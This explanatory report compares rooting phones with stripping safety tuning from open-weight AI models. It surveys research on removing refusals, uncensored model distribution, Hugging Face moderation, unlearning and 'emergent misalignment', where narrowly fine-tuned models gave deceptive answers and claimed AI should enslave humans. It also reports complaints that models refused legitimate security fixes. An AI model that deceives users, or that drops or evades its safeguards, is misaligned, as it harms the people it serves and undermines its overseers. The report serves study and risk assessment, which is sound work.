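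Few developers used these checks at first, as NowSecure reported in *Less than 1% of apps we tested used the Google SafetyNet Attestation* (2017). Netflix was already barring rooted phones that year, though probably for different reasons than a bank would. Malware with root rights might steal from a customer through the banking app, and the bank may have to refund the money. A film service has more reason to worry that customers might copy its films.

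Passing or failing the check does not establish whether a phone is secure. Mulliner (2017) pointed out in *Inside Android's SafetyNet Attestation* that the service compared a phone with its factory state and gave no warning if the phone was vulnerable. A locked phone with years of unpatched flaws could pass, while the same model with a current version of LineageOS would fail. Play Integrity has reduced this problem. On recent versions of Android, its strictest result requires a security update from the past year, but developers can accept weaker results.

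A phone can also fail the check when its owner has kept most of its protection. A Pixel locked with GrapheneOS's key still fails the usual standard because Google's service also requires a Google-approved system. A banking app's developer can accept GrapheneOS by checking the hardware's attestation directly, but this takes extra work for a small number of customers.

Blocking rooted phones can also weaken security. According to Zimperium, people who want to use a bank's app on a rooted phone often switch to newer rooting tools that are harder to detect, and these can expose them to attack. A phone can then pass the bank's check even though it is less secure than before.

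### What owners gain

The clearest benefit is a longer life for phones that their manufacturers have stopped updating. Dozens of Android models now come with a promise of seven years of updates, but many older phones lose support while their hardware still works (Smith, 2026, *You Can Unlock New Updates For Old Android Phones Using This Loophole*). LineageOS supports some of these older phones, and in July 2026 it offered versions based on Android 16.

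Old software is a far more common problem than rooting. In the last quarter of 2025, Taylor found that 15.61% of the Android phones in Certo's scans ran a version that no longer received security updates. That is more than 50 times the share of rooted phones in the company's scans. ARY News' *42% of Android phones now vulnerable to malware, report warns* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 42.1%, which counts every phone with Android 12 or earlier.

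An old phone with a replacement system is still less secure than a new phone. Madaidan's Insecurities criticises many alternative systems for applying security fixes late or not at all, especially fixes for firmware, the low-level software that controls parts such as the modem. A volunteer project usually depends on the manufacturer for firmware and cannot fix it once the manufacturer stops updating it. LineageOS probably reduces security on a phone that still receives updates. On a phone that has had none for three years, it replaces an unsupported system with a maintained one but removes verified boot. An owner who worries more about malicious websites than about thieves may well be better off after the switch.

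Smith warns that a mistake during installation can erase the owner's data or leave the phone temporarily unusable, and that the camera may take worse pictures without the manufacturer's processing software.

Some owners change operating systems for privacy. LineageOS lets them avoid the AI features that manufacturers now install and most of Google's apps. GrapheneOS goes further and lets them deny an app access to the internet. Madaidan's Insecurities describes this as more reliable than the commonly used firewall apps, because an app behind a firewall can still connect through another app, such as the browser. The guide argues against rooting and most alternative systems, so its recommendation of GrapheneOS carries some weight. Owners can get most of the privacy benefits without root access and, on a suitable Pixel, without leaving the bootloader unlocked.

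Removing unwanted software can also improve security. Google reported that criminals were increasingly deceiving manufacturers or their suppliers to get harmful apps onto phones before they were sold. Such apps can have special rights that make them harder to remove. In the first year of a new screening programme, Google stopped 242 versions of phone software that contained harmful apps. If the screening missed one of these apps, the phone's owner might need root rights or a different operating system to remove it.

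Root access also helps with maintenance. Owners can back up the entire phone before a repair and move their apps and settings to another rooted phone. On some models they can limit how far the battery charges, which slows its wear.

Security researchers need rooted phones to watch an app while it runs and see what it stores or sends, which Android would otherwise hide. Talsec attributes part of North America's high rate of this kind of inspection to researchers and professional testers, although its software records each case as an incident. The discovery of KeyRaider depended on similar access. A student at Yangzhou University was the first to spot the attack, and WeipTech's members found the stolen accounts by examining the add-ons on victims' jailbroken phones.

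### Who pays for the risks

Google warns people who install a rooting app on Android and then lets them continue, on the principle that they can "choose the risks that they are willing to take with their devices". This is fair for most of the losses and risks, because they fall on the owner who unlocks the phone. The owner loses the data that unlocking erases, can't use the blocked apps and pays for the damage if the processor overheats. A thief who gets into the phone will usually find the owner's messages and money.

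However, the phone also holds other people's information. Friends who sent private messages and an employer whose email is on the device did not agree to weaker protection. Zimperium argues that one rooted phone could give an attacker a way into a whole organisation. This is a possibility rather than a measured rate, but it explains why employers may ban rooted phones even if their employees are willing to take the risk.

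An infected phone can also be used against strangers. Every phone with iKee searched the network for others to infect, but it could reach only jailbroken iPhones with the same unchanged password, so most owners who had left Apple's restrictions in place were not in danger. KeyRaider's victims had also jailbroken their phones, and they bought apps for 20,000 other people without their agreement. When a bank refunds stolen money, it bears part of the loss and may pass it on to all its customers.

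Somebody else can also root a phone without the owner's consent. Taylor advises people who find their phone rooted, but did not root it themselves, to consider whether someone with physical access has tampered with it. mSpy, the spyware Certo found most often in 2025, is sold for monitoring children, but abusive partners use it to watch adults. A locked bootloader gives people targeted this way some protection against someone who knows them, may know their PIN and can pick up the phone while they sleep.

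## Which protections remain once a model's weights are public?

Two of the usual safeguards remain when a model's weights are public, the safety tuning and the developer's choice to leave some material out of the training data. The others, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, depend on a company controlling access to the model, so someone who runs a downloaded copy can avoid them. Safety tuning has also proved easy to remove. In 2026 researchers undermined it in all 21 open-weight models they tested, and people without the skill to do this can download a model that somebody else has altered. Thousands of these altered models are available, but nobody knows how often people use them to cause harm.

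### The safeguards in order

A company that hosts its own model can intervene at every stage, from choosing the training data to taking the model offline. The table lists the main safeguards in that order.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | Who can switch it off on a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes | Nobody directly, but further training can supply the missing knowledge |
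| Safety tuning | Yes | Anyone who can retrain the model |
| System instructions | No | Whoever runs the model |
| Input and output filters | No, but the developer can publish them separately | Whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring | No | Whoever runs the model |
| Account bans | No | A self-hosted copy needs no account |
| Later fixes | No | Each user, by keeping the old version |
| Withdrawal | No | Each user, by keeping a copy |

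OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes protections built into two open-weight models. OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training text and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. It warned that some businesses would have to add their own safeguards to match those around its hosted products.

Filtering the training data is probably the harder of the two built-in safeguards to undo, because the model never learned the removed material. Results have been mixed, though. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering significantly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and another that found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. It would do little against scam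 emails, which take the same skills as ordinary business letters.

System instructions are text that the operator places before a conversation, for example to keep a shop's chatbot talking about its products. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow these instructions over the user's requests when the two conflict. The weights contain that training but not the instructions themselves, so someone who runs the model at home writes both the instructions and the requests.

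Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user sees it. Casper and colleagues think publishing filters alongside the weights can be very valuable, but note that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

A provider that monitors use of its model can spot a pattern of abuse across hundreds of requests and ban the account behind it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that developers lose this ability entirely when they release the weights. They cannot see abuse or trace it to its source, and users can remove any markers that identify text or images as AI-generated. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, which had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem because it publishes the weights of its own GLM models.

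Hosted and downloaded models differ most in whether the developer can fix or withdraw them after release. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but it helps only the users who choose to install it.

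A company that hosts an open-weight model can restore some of these safeguards for its own customers, but the host, not the model's developer, chooses which ones.

An unlocked phone still has secure hardware and early start-up checks that its owner cannot replace, but the user of a downloaded model can change every weight.

### One scam email, three ways

Suppose someone asks a model for an email that poses as a bank and tricks customers into giving up their passwords.

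On a hosted model, a request for a scam email first goes through an input filter, which may block it. The model will then probably refuse, because of its safety tuning and any instructions from the provider. If the user rewords the request until the model answers, the output filter may still catch the email. Even a request that passes every check can leave a record. The provider may notice when the same account asks for fifty versions, and can then close the account and adjust the filters for everyone. All of these steps can fail, and Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that some harmful requests do get through on the popular chatbots, but a scammer has to get past the safeguards repeatedly.

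When a user runs an unmodified open-weight model on their own hardware, its safety tuning is the only protection left. The model will usually refuse a harmful request that is stated plainly, but the user can reword it any number of times without anyone noticing. Any wording that gets past the tuning will keep working on that copy.

An uncensored model will usually write a phishing email when first asked. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 uncensored models and five unmodified ones. Nearly all the requests were worded plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the uncensored models with 80.0%. In the category that included phishing scripts and other fraud, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the uncensored models did so over 75% of the time.

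Sokhansanj used another AI model to classify the answers, counting partly compliant ones as compliant. Its classifications matched his on 299 of the 300 answers he checked. The averages are approximate because the 20 altered models came from a collection of 8,608, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The tests did not measure whether the scam emails would fool anyone. The five unmodified models also varied a good deal, with one complying with 39% of the requests and the others with 18% or fewer.

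### How removable safety tuning has proved

Sokhansanj chose models that their makers had apparently already altered. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) themselves altered 21 open-weight models to find out whether any would withstand tampering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to make resistant to tampering.

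The team altered each model in nine ways. Seven were meant to undo refusals, and two imitated ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material. For each combination of model and method, the researchers searched for the version that gave the most harmful answers. An automatic scorer rated each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model had complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

A version counted only if it lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This limit matters because a model can lose its abilities along with its refusals. When the researchers dropped the limit, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%. It appeared dangerous on the harmfulness scale but would have been little help to a criminal.

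Even with the limit, the worst result for each of the 21 models was above 0.74. For ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. One of these had scored 0.64 before anyone altered it, so it had little safety tuning to remove. In smaller trials, the highest scores were 0.88 for a model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 for one with 70 billion.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals, though much less. One Llama model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after deliberate attacks. A company that retrains a model to improve its Icelandic could accidentally make it less safe, and might not find out unless it retested the model's refusals.

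These are worst cases that experts found through a systematic search, and they concern only refusals. A score of 0.9 means that the answers were specific and convincing, not that a criminal could act on them successfully. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can do it. Altered versions have still appeared, and in November 2026 a developer was advertising an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 Pro.

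Closed models can lose their protections too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed protections from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service, but adds that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. A provider can restrict or close its fine-tuning service. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, said the weaknesses might not be unique to open models, and called open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

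### Thousands of altered models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards. They don't need the skill if someone else has already removed them. Each phone has to be rooted separately, whereas one person can alter a model and share it with users everywhere.

Most of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, the leading site for publishing AI models. In July 2026, it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. That spring, Michigan Public put the number of models altered with one popular method at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

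Much of the growth came from automation. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracked the supply of altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026. People published about 89 newly altered models a month for most of that period, and about 338 a month after a tool that automated the work came out in November 2025. They most often altered models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on a good home computer or laptop.

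10a Labs found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. The people who make the copies are mostly not the people who alter the models, and three accounts made 52% of the copies. A model is very hard to withdraw because its copies are under other accounts and on other sites. One of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its copies persist elsewhere.

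Some companies sell access to uncensored models. Venice.ai offers 144 models, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as uncensored ones. It commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and charges $0.20 per million tokens sent to one of its uncensored products. Customers don't need technical skill or their own hardware to run a model. Unlike a model on a home computer, a paid service has an operator who could refuse requests or close accounts. Such services seem to have been rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

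Developers also build uncensored models into other programs. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 110 of them mentioned the messaging app Telegram. Someone using a Telegram chatbot may not know which model it runs on.

### What Hugging Face bans and what it removes

Hugging Face's rules prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove a model or suspend an account. The quoted wording comes from ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. According to its *Hugging Face Content Policy*, the policy dates from April 2025 and was still in place in October 2026.

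Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards is not necessarily designing it for cyberattacks. An uncensored model will help write malicious code if asked, but it will also discuss medicine or write crime fiction. Hugging Face therefore has to judge what a model is for, often with only its maker's description as evidence.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. The same developer's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that the developer said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading that version. Stokel-Walker also found models from other developers marketed for cyberattacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when he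 asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

If the company is going by labels, a developer can get around its policy by uploading the same weights under a blander name. But some of the models that remained in November had explicit labels, so a lack of staff or attention may explain why models stayed up as much as the wording of the policy does.

Evidence on image models suggests the same. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* puts consent at the centre of the company's rules, including people's consent to how others depict them. A model built to make sexual images of a real person is therefore a much clearer breach than an uncensored chatbot. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. In July 2026, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with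 AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that researchers were still finding models on the site that would produce such images without the subject's consent.

When one site removes models, users can also upload them to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced many of the models to Civitai, an image-model site that had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its rules in May 2025. Users had re-uploaded some of the deleted models to Hugging Face.

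Hugging Face could still make uncensored models harder to find. Three accounts made over half the compressed copies, so acting against a few accounts would affect far more of the supply than pursuing the many people who each alter one model. It would also affect legitimate users, and the largest of the three accounts has taken thousands of requests from the public. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the popular tool for removing safeguards, is already working to keep it available in case the platforms start removing altered models.

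### Why people want models that do not refuse

Some people want an uncensored model because ordinary ones refuse reasonable requests. Security work is the clearest case, since finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, safety restrictions on leading American models hampered the defenders, who turned to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a complaint by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to fix 15 critical security bugs that Kimi K3 then fixed. This was one developer's account rather than a controlled test.

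Both examples show that unwanted refusals cause real problems. They are weaker arguments for removing safety tuning, because the open-weight models that did the work apparently still had it. A hosted service that let verified security staff ask more sensitive questions might have worked just as well for the defenders.

Security testers have a better argument for using altered models. They may need to see what an attacker's model can do, or use one to produce realistic attacks on their own systems. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that altered models can help catch criminals and support security research. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, said police might use an altered model to simulate a terrorist attack.

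Weidmann objects more broadly to safety tuning, which he calls "censorship". He says a few large companies should not decide which questions everyone else may ask, and he compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use. He thinks people in power will have unrestricted models anyway, and that denying these models to everyone else would lock in that advantage.

Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, an article for the Taiwanese site yam News. The projects that 10a Labs found on GitHub offer little support for this. General chatbots made up 37% of them and cybersecurity tools 16%, and a further 92 projects were for sexual role-play or stories. Many people seem to want to chat or be entertained without refusals, which is neither research nor crime.

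Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 work helped lay the scientific basis for the most popular removal method, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He favours something between models that developers control completely and models with almost no restrictions, with researchers looking for ways to let users customise a model without removing all its safeguards. This would address the complaint about unwanted refusals but not Weidmann's complaint, because somebody would still have to choose which safeguards stay.

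Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models are useful for defence but calls Hugging Face's collection of them "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies technology ethics, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, particularly as nobody can control a model after its release.

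Hunter pointed out that some altered models respond to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards carrying it out. This danger has little to do with information, and a search engine does not offer such encouragement, so Weidmann's comparison does not hold for it.

### Why downloads and tags do not measure misuse

The 8,608 altered models in Sokhansanj's collection had at least 43 million downloads by September 2025. For comparison, one ordinary model that runs on home computers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. The altered models made up about 0.4% of all models on Hugging Face.

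Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, even one that only checks whether a file is there. It counts some users twice because they fetch several compressed versions at once. A program that starts on a fresh rented computer each morning may download the same model every day. The count can also be too low, because a single download may supply a chatbot with thousands of users, and Hugging Face does not count copies that people pass on or get from other sites.

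Tags are no more reliable, because model makers write them and often supply incomplete information, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Lin and colleagues instead looked for links between models and training data, and identified about 11,000 uncensored models in 2025, well above the number tagged a year later. Keyword searches, on the other hand, can include models that don't belong in the count. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which describes many harmless models, and 10a Labs discarded 30% of its search results as irrelevant. Most totals also include copies, so the same altered model can appear several times.

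10a Labs came closer to measuring intent by classifying 25% of the 1,643 GitHub projects as explicitly malicious. But it used an AI model to classify them, did not check the results against human judgement, and defined the category broadly enough to include content that merely exploits the lack of safeguards. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. Publishing a malicious program is also different from using it, and a competent criminal would have little reason to publish one.

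Evidence of misuse has to come from the harm it causes. This evidence is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation and others, report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For text models, Michigan Public reported only anecdotes. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither anecdote establishes whether a model helped anyone commit a crime.

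## Is a model's safety behaviour a separate layer, like a phone's?

A phone's protections are separate components, so someone who switches one off can list what has changed. A language model has no separate safety component, because the same weights produce its knowledge, writing, refusals and honesty or dishonesty. Training on harmless material has often weakened models' refusals by accident, and in some large models, training on one narrow task has led to deceptive or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Both effects vary widely between models. AI agents do have a layer like a phone's, but it is part of the computer they run on, and changing the weights does not alter it.

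### Access and willingness

Android enforces a set of rights for each component, and rooting changes those rights without changing the apps. A photo editor with root rights runs the same code as before, but Android no longer stops it from reading the owner's messages.

Removing safety tuning changes how likely a model is to comply with a request, but it gives the model no new access. A chatbot on a home computer can still only produce text. This likelihood can be called "willingness", though the word need not mean that the model wants anything. A model that refuses to write a scam email still has the skills to write one, because it uses the same skills for genuine letters.

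Safety tuning adjusts the same weights that produce the model's other abilities, so it cannot keep refusals separate from them the way Android keeps apps separate from each other. The download contains no separate file of refusals. When a small model calculates the next token, it usually uses nearly all of its weights, whether the answer is a recipe or a refusal.

A protection is more like a separate layer if it has a defined boundary, is either on or off, can be changed without affecting other parts of the system, can be restored by the owner, and can be verified by other people. A phone's bootloader lock does well on all five criteria. It is one setting in one program, and it is either locked or unlocked. Unlocking it does not alter the secure environment, many owners can restore the factory system and lock the phone again, and apps and services can check the phone's state through attestation.

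### Is there a defined boundary?

The best evidence for a boundary between safety behaviour and the rest of a model is a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which found that refusal depends heavily on a small part of the model's internal activity. Later work partly supports this, but has not found a part of the weights that handles only safety.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model learns to represent harmful content during its original training, and that safety tuning then routes that content to a refusal instead of an answer. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to the weights would affect refusals and answers to science questions. The effect on refusals was more concentrated. A single pattern of change accounted for 49% of it, compared with 27% for the science answers. Refusal therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow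 route, which would help explain why it breaks so easily.

Even if safety behaviour depends on a narrow part of a model, that part may also affect the model's other abilities. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, compared the weights of five Llama and Qwen models before and after safety training and identified the patterns in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers. Changes along these patterns had unusually large effects in both cases, improving the models' maths as readily as they increased harmful answers. If the patterns belonged to safety alone, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training.

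The researchers also trained models on a mixture of maths and harmful material, then tried to filter the harmful part out of the resulting change. The models gave fewer harmful answers, but they also lost some of their new maths skill. Filtering out the supposed safety patterns reduced that skill more than filtering out random ones, and didn't reduce harmful answers any further. The largest model had only 7 billion weights, and the method could detect only fairly simple patterns, so a more complicated boundary remains possible.

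These findings are compatible. A few patterns can control most refusals even though the weights involved also do other work.

Even if refusals could be cleanly separated from a model, the rest of its good conduct would remain part of the model. Suppose a patient asks a medical chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. The question is harmless, so there is no reason to refuse it. A good answer requires information about how the medicines interact, an accurate report of that information and a warning if this patient needs one.

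Researchers have tried to separate out particular knowledge through "unlearning", further training that aims to make a model forget a subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews recent work and reports that models consistently leak what they have supposedly forgotten, for instance when someone rephrases a question or asks it in another language. More training can also bring the knowledge back, which *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes as the most practically relevant threat for open-weight models. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) similarly describes removing deceptive behaviour from open-weight models, then restoring it with ordinary fine-tuning on a few dozen examples. Unlearning of this kind probably makes knowledge or behaviour harder to reach without deleting it.

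### Is the state on or off?

A model's refusals are a matter of degree. In Sokhansanj's tests, unmodified models complied with some unsafe requests, and uncensored ones refused some. The result also depends on when and how a model is tested.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council studied this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They took four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained them further on five harmless datasets, covering school maths, science, reading comprehension and general instructions. They used four settings for each combination of model and dataset, for a total of 80 training runs. After each of five passes through the data, they asked the model 1,840 unsafe questions.

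Harmful answers generally increased during the first two passes of training and then declined. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. Both models with 8 billion weights were about as harmful as before, and a Qwen model with 4 billion was less harmful. A company could therefore have concluded that training had damaged its model if it tested after the second pass, but not if it waited until after the fifth.

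Some of the apparent damage came from the tests. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe question with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe even though they contained no useful information. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also compared a judge that looked for compliance with one that looked for harm, and the two often disagreed. A model that responds to a dangerous question with general information and a warning has not refused, but its answer may be harmless.

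In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, an earlier study from the same institution, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. The results also depend on the model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) reports that safety did not change in a consistent direction across all the fine-tuned models it covers. Gemma became less safe in all 11 hazard categories, while Llama held up best.

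Unlike the orange screen, which means the same thing on every unlocked Pixel, a refusal rate means little without knowing which questions the model was asked, who or what judged its answers, and which stage of training produced the result.

### Does a change stay local?

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can change how it behaves in others, whereas unlocking a phone's bootloader does not change how its calculator adds. By 2023, researchers had reported that training on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals.

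Guo and colleagues trained models on 100 harmless examples. Before this training, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in a standard test. Afterwards, the worst affected complied with 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. An earlier theory was that a few unusual examples cause the damage by pulling the weights against the safety tuning. To test this, Guo and colleagues compared the examples that conflicted most with the safety tuning, those that conflicted least and a random selection. All three did similar damage, so screening out the worst examples would probably not have prevented it.

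Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* by training models on 1,000 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals. A Llama model with 8 billion weights complied with almost none of the researchers' questions about biological weapons before this training and with 86% afterwards. The effect varied widely between models. A Llama model with 1 billion weights rose from 2% to 26%, while the smallest Qwen model fell from 74% to 59%.

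Models built for real uses show the same mixed results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen models they came from. The smaller medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the larger scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training had made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe, but had consistently made UltraMedical safer. Specialising a model does not have to make it less safe, but developers cannot assume that it will stay as safe as it was.

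The large losses that Guo and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw. Timing may explain part of the difference, because 100 examples cover only the beginning of training, when Vishnubhotla's models were also at their worst. But timing cannot explain all of it, since 1,000 examples did heavy damage in Dombrowski's tests. Differences in models, training material and judges probably explain much of the rest.

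Tse and colleagues class this loss of safety as an accident risk, separate from misuse. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know it has happened to their models. Someone who unlocks a phone has to confirm the choice on a warning screen, but fine-tuning software has no obvious point at which to show one.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Training can also make a model behave badly without removing its refusals. Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment" in February 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user.

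The model learned the task, writing insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also began to give alarming answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. These included illegal advice, praise for Nazi ideology and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

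To find the cause, the researchers trained other models for comparison. Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code. A model that learns to provide flawed code without telling the user about the flaws may also be learning to act like an assistant that deceives its users.

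Models trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests, but did not show the broad misconduct seen in models trained on insecure code. The insecure-code models mostly kept refusing plainly harmful requests, yet gave malicious advice to people who had asked for nothing harmful. They would have passed a test of refusals, so passing such a test does not prove that a model's honesty and judgement are intact.

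### How common the broad effect is

The headline figure of 20% comes from a few questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the original team fixed in advance. They ran a larger test, with 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and power-seeking. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, so that any general effect of fine-tuning would cancel out.

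The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. It was much less common in open-weight models. Of the 12 tested, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs, and both have more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned in one run. Similarly, a 2025 study by Dickson, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found rates well under 1% in open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights.

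Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before their other answers deteriorated. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping, but they had studied only one Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The later result is stronger evidence because it covers a wider range of models. However, early stopping works only if a developer tests for misconduct during training and knows what to look for.

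It is uncertain what to look for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misconduct across eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training material. Models with similar overall rates of misconduct behaved very differently in detail. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training material. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on apparently innocent material, an outdated classification of birds, unexpectedly shifted a model's identity. It also cites critics who consider such narrow training unrealistic and recommend mixing in ordinary material.

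The misconduct may still have a common mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. Three of the five most important heads were in the same locations in every misaligned model it examined. If this holds more widely, developers might be able to monitor those heads, although the heads involved in misconduct may also have other uses.

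Fine-tuning on a narrow task seems unlikely to cause broad misconduct in the small models that most people can run at home. If the risk keeps rising with size, it is greater for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Few of the people who fine-tune models that large will have compared the result with a copy trained on better examples.

### Can the original be restored?

Anyone who regrets changing an open-weight model can restore it exactly by downloading the original weights again or using a copy they kept. Unlike a phone with a blown fuse, the restored model carries no trace of the change.

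Restoring the original model removes useful training along with harmful training, so a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records would have to fine-tune it again. It also doesn't affect copies that other people have altered.

Repairing an altered model is less certain than replacing it. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a small number of safety examples. Simply starting every answer with the same refusal-style words halved the rate of harmful answers, without any change to the weights. The models could evidently still recognise harmful requests. But these results cover only refusals, and the repaired model still differs from the original.

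Rao and colleagues are more sceptical about quick repairs. They took models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and at first the models appeared to recover quickly. Most of this recovery disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences in answer length. A developer who has the choice should therefore go back to the original weights and train again with better material.

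### Can others verify the state?

Anyone with a model's file can calculate its hash, a fingerprint like the ones a phone uses to check its software, and compare it with the hash the developer published. If the two match, the weights are the same.

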